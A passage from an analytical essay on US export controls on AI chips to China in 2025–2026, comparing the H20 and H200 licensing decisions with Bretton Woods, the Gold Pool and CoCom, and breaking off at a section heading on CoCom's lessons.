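Doubt about Washington's commitment can make the controls harder to maintain. A Dutch or Japanese government that expects Washington to resume sales to China has less reason to hold back its own companies, so Washington has to press it harder. A chipmaker that expects a reversal will keep lobbying for one. Chinese negotiators who have won one concession may hold out for another. After Washington agreed to sell the H200, an expert writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, warned that China might ask for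 Blackwell next, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200. The expert also noted that a change in the administration's China policy could bring the controls back.

These effects are probably weaker than in a currency market, where a trader gains by selling before the peg breaks and can do so within minutes. Allied governments change their policies slowly, and Nvidia would lobby to sell chips in China even if everyone else thought the rules were permanent. So in chip controls h probably matters more than x. The US decisions of 2025 and 2026 mostly support this.

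### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rules. It scores only about 2,400 on the TPP scale, against 15,800 for an H100, but its fast memory makes it useful for running already-trained models. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia warned investors that it might have to write off up to $5.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

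Until then, the chip industry had put little public pressure on the government over China. When the administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China access to leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). The ban led Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, to lobby President Trump in person, and in July the administration said it would allow the sales. Security experts, including former officials from Trump's first term, protested in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the licences. Lutnick defended the sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

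China had not closed the gap in compute in those three months, so the margin model can't explain the change. The ban had become politically harder to keep, because Nvidia was losing billions and trade talks with Beijing were under way, and that can explain it. There is little sign that doubts about the ban helped to end it, but the reversal gave people a reason to doubt the next ban.

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their proceeds from H20 and MI308 sales in China in exchange for permission to make those sales. The arrangement was legally awkward because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. When Trump agreed in December to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, the government's share became a 25 percent tariff on chips entering the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the government can collect the tariff only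 if the chips pass through the United States on their way to China.

These payments give the government a small financial reason to keep approving sales. If an H200 costs $25,000, a 25 percent tariff on 880,000 of them would raise $5.5 billion, about 0.1 percent of annual federal revenue. Trade diplomacy and industry lobbying were probably much more important.

### The January 2026 rule

The H200 is a far bigger concession than the H20. It performs as many operations per second as an H100 and has more and faster memory. On 15 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) established that BIS would judge applications case by case if the chip was already on sale in the United States, had a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, and had a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200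 and AMD's MI325X fall within these limits.

An exporter must also certify that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for chips, and factories will not divert capacity that would otherwise serve them
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received
- the buyer will screen its own customers and keep barred users from renting the chips remotely
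- an independent laboratory in the United States will test every shipment, for which it may examine a sample

The laboratory confirms what the chip can do, but BIS has to rely much more on the buyer to learn who uses it. Chinese companies can't use the new policy to equip their data centres outside China and Macau, because BIS still presumes it will deny licences for chips bound for those sites.

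The 50 percent limit allows the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. CNAS starts from an estimate that Nvidia had sold two million H200s in total and assumes that 85 percent of them, or 1.7 million, went to US customers. Half of that is 850,000, and AMD's chips make up the rest. By comparison, the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap for India was about 50,000 H100s over three years.

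*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that 890,000 H200s would increase China's processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 baseline. On the same basis, a million would add about 280 percent. These percentages depend heavily on the baseline, which works out to roughly 350,000 H200s. If that were all of China's computing power, the single site in Inner Mongolia would hold more than a fifth of it. The baseline therefore probably leaves out much of the compute China already has, and the percentage increase over China's full total would be smaller.

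The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Nvidia and AMD applied to sell more than that.

### How many chips reached China

On 19 November 2026, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licence records. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) gives the main figures. The companies had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips to buyers with Chinese ties, and by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and BYD 4,000. The Pentagon lists all four as having ties to the Chinese military.

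BIS therefore rejected or left undecided about three quarters of the requested volume. But the number it approved is very close to CNAS's estimate of the maximum the January rule would allow. If that estimate is right, BIS approved almost the whole allowance in about five months, and the volume limit restrained sales more than the case-by-case review did.

Far fewer chips arrived in China than the more than 879,000 the U.S. approved. The entries in the U.S. records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In June, Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reported that Chinese authorities were not letting domestic AI companies buy the chips. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) dates the first shipments to the summer.

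The best evidence on deliveries comes from Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped these shipments, but she did not explain why.

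AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) describes a much larger stock. Two people familiar with the matter said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing to let them in. Those chips can't all be part of the $2.4 billion, because they would have cost only $4,000 each. Nvidia may not have counted most of them as sold, or the sources may have been wrong. One source said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

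| Stage | H200s and comparable chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by Nvidia and AMD | More than 3.4 million | ABC News |
| Approved by BIS by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 | ABC News |
| Reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | AsiaOne |
| Sold by Nvidia, August to October 2026 | 80,000 to 96,000 at the assumed price | Calculated from Reuters |

Licensed deliveries to mainland China were therefore probably below 100,000 chips, or about a tenth of what Washington had approved. Chinese companies can also buy less powerful chips that comply with the export rules. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of one such Nvidia graphics card, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

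The decision to license H200s has therefore changed the compute ratio much less than either its supporters or its critics expected. Beijing limited the damage to the American lead and could stop doing so at any time. If it let in the H200s that are in Hong Kong, China could receive several times as many as Nvidia sold it in the autumn quarter, without any new decision in Washington.

### Treasury against Commerce

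The example above treats the government as one person with one view of costs and benefits, but in 2026 the US government was badly divided. *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), an Axios article based on six sources, reports that Trump approved action in May, in August and again on 5 November against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Each time, the sources said, Lutnick and his under secretary Jeffrey Kessler held it up.

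At the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the heads of the State and Defense Departments, and the US Trade Representative wanted to go ahead with the controls. Lutnick warned that doing so would start a trade war. Trump sided with the others, and Lutnick then offered to come back with options. The Commerce Department denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick, and most of the account comes from anonymous officials, several of whom clearly wanted the controls.

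But some of the disagreement soon became public. Speaking about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, Bessent said on 13 November that he was frustrated and that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the day before, over a reported affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence reportedly suspected of spying for China. Megaspeed has denied shipping chips to China illegally.

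Two days later the Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump was due to visit China that same week, and Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) notes that officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response.

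China's chip production had hardly changed between May and November, but the scandal made it harder to do nothing because it made the delay embarrassing and removed the industry's most effective lobbyist. Sweden's defence of the krona was also sensitive to events that had little to do with its reserves, though those events weakened the defence, while the scandal strengthened the defence of the chip controls.

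The six months of delay also show how much depends on the department that issues the rules. Obstfeld mentions a model by Velasco in which a divided government loses its reserves because each ministry ignores the harm to the government as a whole. Commerce was in a similar position if, as its critics said, it cared more than other departments about sales and avoiding trade disputes. It could put off writing the controls without having to persuade the president to abandon them.

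Even the winning side wanted to close a gap in the controls while leaving the H200 policy alone, so the dispute was not between opponents and supporters of chip sales either. Bessent said on 13 November that Trump wanted China to receive nothing above an H100, although BIS had been approving H200s for almost a year. A week later, with the rental rule in place, he said that the chip restrictions were the proper ones and that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions.

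### Whether Congress can make the commitment firmer

American chip controls are easy to reverse because they rest almost entirely on executive discretion. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS change its rules without public comment or a waiting period, and the January rule took effect the day it was published. If Congress wrote a ban into law, a president would need the votes of both chambers to lift it.

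In the example, if a statute makes leaving the regime cost the government an extra 3, the government will defend it up to a cost of 9 instead of 6. Expectations then decide the outcome when hardship is between 5 and 9, rather than between 2 and 6, so a regime with a hardship of 4 is safe whatever anyone expects. Allies and chipmakers would also have less reason to plan for a reversal, which would lower the cost of defending the regime.

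By early December 2026 Congress was close to passing such a law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and his was the last approval needed. The most important of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.

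Before the bills could become law, both chambers still had to pass the combined defence bill and Trump had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, which makes it a good bill to attach other measures to, but negotiators had dropped another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous year's version. The political mood was more favourable this time. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes growing anger at Nvidia in both parties after the scandal.

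The ban would do less than its supporters hope. BIS already presumes denial for Nvidia's main Blackwell chips, which exceed the limits in the January rule, so for now the act would mostly prevent the government from approving them later. It would leave case-by-case review of the H200 in place. If Trump signed it in December 2026 and Congress did not extend it, an 18-month ban would end in June 2028, while he was still in office, so it would not constrain the next president.

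Congress also depends on the executive to enforce its laws. The AI Diffusion Rule stayed on the books for eighteen months while officials ignored it, and they can ignore a statute too, although that is legally riskier. Congress's power to publish licensing records may help. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) describes the November release as the most detailed in the history of the Export Control Reform Act. Reuters had already named some of the approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, but the records added official figures for individual companies. Regular disclosure would make it harder for a department to loosen the controls quietly, and Congress could require it even if it can't agree on which chips to ban.

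## Bretton Woods and the conflict between selling chips and withholding them

Even if Congress makes a ban on chip sales harder to lift, the reasons for wanting to lift it will remain. The US government wants to keep frontier chips away from China, but also wants the world to keep buying American chips. If each aim defeats the other in the long run, the controls will be unstable no matter who runs the Commerce Department. The best-known example of this kind of conflict is Bretton Woods, the currency system that Western governments set up at the end of the Second World War. The United States had to supply the world with dollars, but the more it supplied, the harder it became to believe that it would exchange them for gold.

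### Triffin's dilemma

Governments designed the system in 1944 at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire. The United States promised to sell gold to foreign central banks at $35 an ounce, and the other members fixed their currencies against the dollar. Each central bank bought or sold dollars to hold its rate, and could change the rate if it was badly out of line with the economy. The system did not work fully until the end of 1958, when western European countries let people exchange their currencies freely for trade.

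Within a year the economist Robert Triffin was telling Congress that the system could not last. *Triffin* (Bordo and McCauley, 2017) sets out his reasoning. Central banks backed their own money with reserves of gold or foreign currency, so a growing world economy needed growing reserves. There was too little new gold to meet that need, because the price of $35 an ounce was low compared with other goods, which discouraged mining, and the main sellers, South Africa and the Soviet Union, were unreliable. Central banks therefore accumulated dollars, each a claim on an American gold stock that was not growing.

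Once the claims exceeded the gold, the United States could not honour them all, and every central bank had a reason to convert its dollars before the others did. Washington would have to raise interest rates to persuade the banks to keep their dollars, and Triffin expected a worldwide depression to follow. But if Washington stopped the outflow of dollars early, other countries would run short of reserves, and prices and trade would fall anyway. He saw only one solution, an international money that no single country issued.

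American liabilities to all foreigners reached the value of the gold stock in 1958. Liabilities to foreign governments and central banks alone reached it in 1964, or in 1962 counting the dollars that central banks kept in European banks. Yet the United States kept selling gold to central banks until 1971. Triffin also expected prices to fall, but they rose. He later admitted that he had been "totally wrong" about how many dollars foreign central banks would tolerate.

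Emile Despres, Charles Kindleberger and Walter Salant disputed the argument in 1966. They compared the United States to a bank, which takes in short-term deposits, makes long-term loans and never holds enough cash to repay everyone at once. Depositors don't mind as long as they trust the bank. Bordo and McCauley support this view by pointing out that the American gold position after the war was no worse than Britain's in 1900, and that it took the First World War to break the pound's link to gold. Critics answered that even sound banks suffer runs, and that no institution stood ready to lend to the United States during one.

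### The Gold Pool

In October 1960 the price of gold on the London market jumped to $40 an ounce, well above the official price of $35, because buyers feared that John F. Kennedy would follow inflationary policies if he won the presidency. The gap showed that investors doubted the official price, and it let any central bank profit by buying gold from the US Treasury and selling it in London. American and British officials sold enough gold to bring the London price down, but when it came under pressure again in 1961, the Americans asked their allies to share the cost.

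In *The Gold Pool (1961-1968) and the Fall of the Bretton Woods System*, Bordo, Monnet and Naef (2017) use central bank archives to reconstruct what followed. Eight central banks pledged a total of $270 million in gold. The United States put up half, Germany 11 percent, Britain, France and Italy 9 percent each, and Switzerland, the Netherlands and Belgium 4 percent each. The Bank of England traded for all of them. It sold gold to keep the London price below $35.20 an ounce, roughly what Treasury gold cost after fees and shipping, and from 1962 it also bought gold for the members when the price was low. The members never signed a formal agreement, and they kept their quotas and trades secret.

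From 1962 to 1965 the Pool bought $1.4 billion more gold than it sold, partly because bad harvests forced the Soviet Union to sell gold to pay for grain. Conditions changed in the autumn of 1964, when the pound weakened around a British election. The gold price then rose slowly towards the ceiling, and from September 1966 the members had to keep raising the limit on what the Pool could sell.

France was already an unwilling partner. In February 1965 President de Gaulle announced that France would exchange its surplus dollars for American gold, because he objected to a system that let the United States run deficits that other countries could not. In June 1967, when the members raised the limit again, the Banque de France quietly declined to share any further losses. The public found out only in November.

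By then Britain had devalued the pound, on 18 November 1967. The pound was the world's second reserve currency, and investors who had just seen Britain break an official promise bet against the dollar, even though a weaker pound might have been expected to make the dollar more attractive.

| Month | Pool's net gold sales, $ million | Limit on sales, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| October 1967 | 64 | 520 |
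| November 1967 | 387 | 1,370 |
| December 1967 | 307 | 1,370 |
| January 1968 | 74 | 1,370 |
| February 1968 | 54 | 2,570 |
| March 1968 | 492 | 2,570 |

These figures come from the Bank of England's dealing records and may be too low, since a 1968 summary puts the Pool's total deficit from the end of 1965 at $3.7 billion. Sales slowed briefly in January after Washington announced capital controls, but on 14 March alone the Pool lost $372 million. The members closed the London market, wound up the Pool and let the private price of gold float, but they kept trading gold among themselves at $35 an ounce.

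For the next three years the United States pressed other governments not to ask for gold, so its promise to convert dollars into gold was mostly nominal. President Nixon suspended it on 15 August 1971, after learning that France and Britain intended to convert dollars. Governments agreed on new exchange rates that December and abandoned them in March 1973.

### Rival explanations for the collapse

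Bordo and colleagues find little support for the view that the Pool failed because its members let each other down. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen argued that it had no means of preventing free-riding, and several writers have singled out France. But France was no longer buying gold from the Treasury in 1967, and in the statistical tests by Bordo and colleagues, French gold purchases had no measurable effect on how much the Pool had to sell. About three quarters of the fall in American gold reserves in the last quarter of 1967 came from the Pool's own sales in London, in which the members were cooperating as they had promised.

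They blame the pound for the timing and American inflation for the underlying weakness. From 1965 the Federal Reserve created money to accommodate the deficits from the Vietnam War and new social programmes, and investors had good reason to doubt that a dollar would still be worth a thirty-fifth of an ounce of gold. The inflation is well documented, but the statistical link between the pound and gold is weaker than their account suggests. Before the devaluation, movements in the pound explain only about 1 percent of the daily variation in the gold price. The sixfold jump in the Pool's sales that November is much better evidence of the pound's role.

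Neither account explains why the fixed exchange rates lasted five years longer than the Pool. Goldstein and Neumeyer (2026) offer a reason in *I Don't Want Your Dollars*. In Krugman's model of a currency crisis, a central bank defends a weak currency until it runs out of reserves. Germany was defending a weak dollar against its own strong mark, and it could print as many marks as it needed to buy dollars. The limit was its willingness to keep buying. Every purchase put more marks into circulation at home and added to Germany's dollar holdings, which would lose value if the fixed rate broke. On 5 May 1971 the Bundesbank, the German central bank, bought $1 billion in the first 40 minutes of trading and then stopped.

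Goldstein and Neumeyer call this a reverse speculative attack. In their model the fixed rate collapses after

T = ln(A) / (US credit growth − partner's credit growth)

years, where credit means the central bank's lending at home, and A is larger when the partner is willing to hold more dollars. From 1968 to 1973 that credit grew by about 8 percent a year in the United States and 3.7 percent in Germany. If A were 1.5, an invented value, the rate would last about nine years. If a more patient partner raised A to 2, it would last about sixteen. It would last indefinitely only if credit grew equally fast in both countries or the partner would accept dollars without limit.

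The model also fits the exceptions. Italian credit grew faster than American credit, and speculators attacked the lira instead of the dollar. But Goldstein and Neumeyer take the partner's limit as given, so they can't explain why Germany reached it in May 1971 rather than a year earlier. Krugman himself doubted that such models applied to Bretton Woods. When the economist Peter Garber proposed one in 1993, Krugman replied that these models were parables about capital flight from Latin America.

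The formula has the same form as the one for how long a sponsor's margin in compute lasts, with a difference in growth rates in the denominator. The recipient's willingness also matters. The United States could supply dollars only as long as other countries would accept them, and a strategy of making China dependent on American chips similarly requires Beijing to let them in.

### A chip version of the dilemma

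Nobody seems to have published a chip version of Triffin's argument. The nearest thing is a proposal of a different kind, in CSIS's *Turning the AI Revolution into Dollar Dominance*, from a Washington think tank. It would let countries buy leading-edge chips only if they agreed to settle their exports of AI services in dollars. A true chip version of the dilemma would need four claims to hold:

- Sales abroad, including to China, pay for the research that keeps American chips ahead.
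- Customers who use American chips come to depend on American hardware and software.
- Withholding chips from China preserves the American lead in compute.
- Withholding them also pushes customers towards alternatives, which in time costs the United States both the sales and the control.

If all four are true, every policy undermines the lead it is meant to protect, because selling chips gives up part of that lead now, while refusing to sell loses the market that supports it later.

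Those who favour selling argue mainly that it makes buyers dependent on American technology. Phenomenal World reports that Jensen Huang argued to Trump in 2025 that America is better off if China depends on US-designed chips than if it has none. Huang had an obvious financial interest in this conclusion, which is a reason to check his argument but doesn't make it wrong. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has drawn a comparison with Huawei's exports of 5G equipment. A country that has built its phone network from one company's equipment can't easily switch, and he would like American AI to have that advantage.

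The case for withholding chips depends on how many the most capable models need. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, expected these models to need millions of chips by 2026 or 2027 and argued that well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers and with other buyers for chips. Asia Society's *America's technology siege is working* adds that the controls are working as intended if Chinese companies have to use worse hardware or rent it abroad, and that selling H200s would undo this.

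### How much Nvidia depends on China

The claim about research funding is now weak for Nvidia. Its $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China made up about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in total revenue it reported for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026.

Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research, sales and administration, were $9.2 billion. It paid shareholders three times as much, $28.1 billion, in dividends and share buybacks. At its current profit margin on each chip, Nvidia could cover its operating expenses with about $12 billion of revenue a quarter, so its sales could fall by almost nine tenths before it had to consider cutting research to stay solvent.

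Nvidia also expects revenue of $130 billion in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027, assuming no sales of data-centre computing chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That quarter has an extra week, but weekly revenue would still rise by about 4 percent from the previous quarter.

The 2 percent leaves out some Chinese demand. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips abroad, and they have reportedly ordered more than $35 billion worth of Nvidia's less powerful graphics cards. Delivering all of those cards within a year would add about 8 percent to Nvidia's sales at the current rate. But the existing rules allow Nvidia to sell them, so a ban on better chips would not cost it that money. Selling all of the roughly 880,000 chips that BIS approved by May, at $25,000 each, would have brought in $22 billion, less than 5 percent of a year's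 revenue at the current rate.

The argument would have been stronger a few years ago, because Nvidia was much smaller. Its quarterly revenue was $57 billion as recently as autumn 2025. The argument may also be stronger today for makers of chipmaking equipment, for whom China is a far more important customer.

### Whether selling creates dependence

A company that buys Nvidia's chips usually also adopts CUDA, the software platform programmers use to run calculations on them. Switching to another make of chip means rewriting and retesting code, so customers do become dependent on Nvidia, but it is less clear how far that dependence extends. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* points out that American chips run Chinese models well. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular family of openly available models, and many of the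 companies using such Chinese models are Western ones with American chips. A phone network built by Huawei needs Huawei's equipment and support for years, whereas the owner of an Nvidia chip can change models in an afternoon. Selling chips may therefore keep customers attached to Nvidia, but it does little for American AI developers.

Skilled programmers can also reduce their dependence on CUDA. ICLE, an American law and economics institute, describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek worked around the slow links between its H800 chips. DeepSeek's engineers wrote instructions at a lower level than CUDA and assigned 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15 percent, to communication. The restriction on link speed gave them experience of working without Nvidia's standard tools, but they did this work on Nvidia hardware and would have had to start again on Huawei's.

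The biggest problem for the dependence argument is that Beijing understands it. In 2026, Chinese authorities kept most of the approved H200s out of the country, even though Chinese internet companies wanted them. Like the Bundesbank in 1971, Beijing limits how much it will take from the United States, although it does so to protect its chipmakers rather than its currency. Washington can make China dependent only as far as the Chinese government allows. This reduces the influence the United States can gain by selling chips, and therefore the influence it loses by withholding them.

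### Whether withholding preserves the lead

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. About 2.7 million of China's were chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules and sold there legally. Without them, China would have had 1.9 million, and the ratio of China's chips to America's would have been 0.13 instead of 0.32. The figures count chips without adjusting for performance, leave out smuggled chips, and include planned sales that the H20 ban interrupted. Even so, they suggest that legal sales contributed more to China's stock than its own factories did.

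CSIS is cautious about the value of this lead. If China gathered its chips in one place, it already had enough to match the largest American training cluster of the time, which used about 100,000. The shortage would become decisive only if a single frontier model needed millions of chips, which CSIS expected by 2030. The value of withholding chips therefore depends on how long it can continue, which depends on whether customers leave.

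China does plan to stop relying on American technology. Huawei aims to remove American components from its whole supply chain, including chip design software. It has been replacing American technology since the United States restricted it in 2019, three years before the controls on AI chips. Selling H200s in 2026 did not persuade Beijing to change course, and a government that has lost access once would be unwise to assume it won't happen again. China's reason to replace American technology therefore no longer depends much on this year's licensing policy. More sales might still slow the process by taking customers from Chinese chipmakers, and Beijing's refusal to admit the H200s suggests that it takes this possibility seriously.

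### What happens when chips are scarce

Triffin's dilemma was hard because nothing could replace the dollar quickly. Nvidia, by contrast, can sell the chips it withholds from China elsewhere, perhaps at the same price, as long as other customers are waiting. Withholding them then costs the company almost nothing and doesn't reduce its research budget.

Scarcity also makes chip sales to China more harmful to the American lead. Selling China chips equal to 6 percent of American compute raises the ratio of Chinese to American compute from 0.14 to 0.20 if Nvidia can make extra chips. If Nvidia has to divert them from American customers, the American total shrinks and the ratio rises to 0.21. The difference is small, but in that case Nvidia also earns no additional revenue from the sale.

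The newest chips are probably scarce. Nvidia's revenue has doubled in a year, and secwatch.observer reports that its commitments to buy supplies have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion. A company makes such commitments when it expects to sell everything it can get, though it can be mistaken. In January, BIS required exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders, which suggests that it also thought capacity was tight.

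Some older chips seem to have no American customer waiting for them. Two people told reporters that Nvidia had left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which it would have little reason to do if American customers were waiting for all of them. The H20 is a clearer case, because Nvidia had designed it for China and faced billions in write-offs when the ban came. Factories can switch to a different chip before production starts, but a finished chip that suits only one market is worth little when that market closes. Withholding chips therefore costs the least when the government announces it before factories commit their capacity, and the most when it reverses a permission that a company has already relied on.

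For now, the United States can refuse to sell its best chips to China, sell them to other buyers, and keep both the revenue and its lead. It does face a modest conflict between selling and withholding older chips, but this has more to do with one company's profits than with the country's ability to stay ahead.

### What would make the conflict bind

Triffin expected trouble to start when dollar claims exceeded the value of the US gold stock. Bordo and McCauley complain that later arguments made in his name have no such turning point. One of these arguments is that supplying the world with safe dollar assets forces the United States to run damaging trade deficits. Bossone's *Not Triffin, not Miran* attributes it to Stephen Miran, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers. The chip version does have a turning point, which comes when Nvidia and its American rivals can make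 more chips than permitted customers want to buy.

After that, every chip denied to China is a lost sale. A slump in AI investment could bring this about quickly, and Nvidia's $390 billion of commitments would make it worse, because the company would have to pay for supplies it could not use. Political pressure to reopen the Chinese market would be much greater than it was over the H20. Nvidia could probably still afford its research, but smaller American chipmakers might not be able to, and all of them would object to a policy that kept a willing customer away.

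The conflict would also become harder to resolve if Chinese companies had enough good chips to export. Today a government that dislikes American conditions has few other suppliers. If China could make a credible offer, the United States would start to lose customers well beyond China by restricting sales to third countries. Plans such as the dollar-settlement scheme would add to the problem, since they work only if most countries buy American chips.

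Washington's present compromise is to sell China chips that are a generation or two old. These chips have to be better than anything Huawei offers in quantity to keep Chinese customers, but well below what American companies use to protect the American lead. The January 2026 rule sets the upper limit as a fixed number, so the permitted chips fall further behind the American frontier each year unless BIS raises it. Huawei's chips, meanwhile, are improving towards that limit. Once they reach it, Chinese customers will have little reason to buy what Washington allows, and BIS will have to choose between raising the limit and giving up the market.

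## Keeping supplier countries together, from CoCom to chipmaking equipment

How soon Huawei's chips reach that limit depends partly on machines that American companies don't make. Advanced lithography machines come from ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan. Tokyo Electron, also in Japan, competes with American firms in tools that deposit and etch layers of material on a wafer. If the Dutch and Japanese governments let these companies keep selling and repairing machines in China, an American ban mainly moves business from American companies to foreign ones. Washington therefore has to keep a small group of suppliers together, even though each could earn more in the short run by selling to China.

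### A game between suppliers

Economists study this problem as a repeated game, in which players face the same choice repeatedly and can react to what the others did before. Suppose a supplier country gains C a year while it keeps to the agreed restrictions. If it secretly sells to the target, it gains more, D a year, until its partners find out after k years. They punish it, and it gains only P a year from then on. The country values a gain next year at d times the same gain this year, and a gain the year after at d² times, where d is between 0 and 1.

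Keeping the rules for ever is worth C/(1 − d). Cheating is worth

[D × (1 − d^k) + P × d^k] / (1 − d)

and the country cooperates if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

d^k ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)

The top of the fraction is what a country gains from each year of undetected cheating, and the bottom is how far its income falls when its partners catch it. With invented payoffs of C = 10, D = 16 and P = 6, the fraction is 0.6. The value of d must then be at least 0.60 if the partners notice within one year, 0.77 if they take two years, and 0.88 if they take four. A government with a d of 0.80 would therefore keep the rules if its partners noticed within two years, and break them if they took four.

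A government's d depends on both its patience and the regime's chance of surviving, because nobody will punish a cheat after the regime has collapsed. If patience alone would give a d of 0.95, but the government thinks the regime has a 90 percent chance of surviving each year, its d falls to about 0.86. With detection after four years, that is low enough to make cheating worthwhile. American reversals like the one over the H20 can weaken an ally's reasons to comply in this way, even if complying costs it no more than before.

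### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

The longest test of such an arrangement was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which the United States and its allies limited the technology they sold to the Soviet bloc. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, use its history to judge the controls on China. CoCom's members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, 17 countries by the end. Like the Gold Pool, CoCom had no founding treaty, because several governments did not want to draw attention to their discrimination against Soviet trade. Delegates met in Paris to agree on lists of restricted goods, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws.

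This worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the members had settled on a narrow embargo, but in the 1970s they began to undermine it with exceptions. A member could ask to sell a listed item if the item had lost its military importance or the buyer was unlikely to use it for military purposes. During détente, the thaw in relations with Moscow, the exceptions ran into the thousands each year, and the United States asked for many of them. One allowed an American company, Bryant Grinder, to sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped it improve its missile guidance.

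American officials were meanwhile trying to lengthen the list. A 1976 Pentagon report argued that knowing how to make a product mattered more than the product itself, and the department later drew up a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas, including software and computer networking. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed its partners to restrict even ordinary personal computers.

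A longer list makes cheating more attractive. Members lose sales that used to be legal, so C falls, while the income from ignoring the rules stays the same. If C drops from 10 to 8 in the example, the d needed when cheating is detected after one year rises from 0.60 to 0.80. Members also have more goods to watch, so detection probably takes longer.

The worst quarrel was over a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop working on it. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that Washington hardly consulted its allies, who saw the gas as a way to depend less on OPEC's oil. Margaret Thatcher said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to honour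 their contracts, and within months Reagan withdrew the sanctions. Because the allies had resisted together, he would have had to punish most of western Europe at once to enforce them.

Companies committed the best-known violation. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, turned down Soviet requests for advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were already selling similar ones. It then worked with Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian company, to supply the machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make propellers so quiet that NATO had trouble tracking the submarines. American investigators exposed the sale in 1987, several years after the machines had arrived. The French government later said that its companies' machines had been only "slightly above" the limit. This case comes closest to the game, because detection was slow and an unpunished competitor made obeying the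 rules seem pointless.

CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 participants, including Russia, and is not aimed at any particular country. Participants share a control list and exchange information about exports, but each government decides what to sell and to whom. Although the most advanced lithography machines are on the list, the arrangement does not require any participant to refuse to sell them to China. Russia has also obstructed updates to the list. The United States has therefore negotiated its chip controls with one or two governments at a time.

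### How good a guide CoCom is

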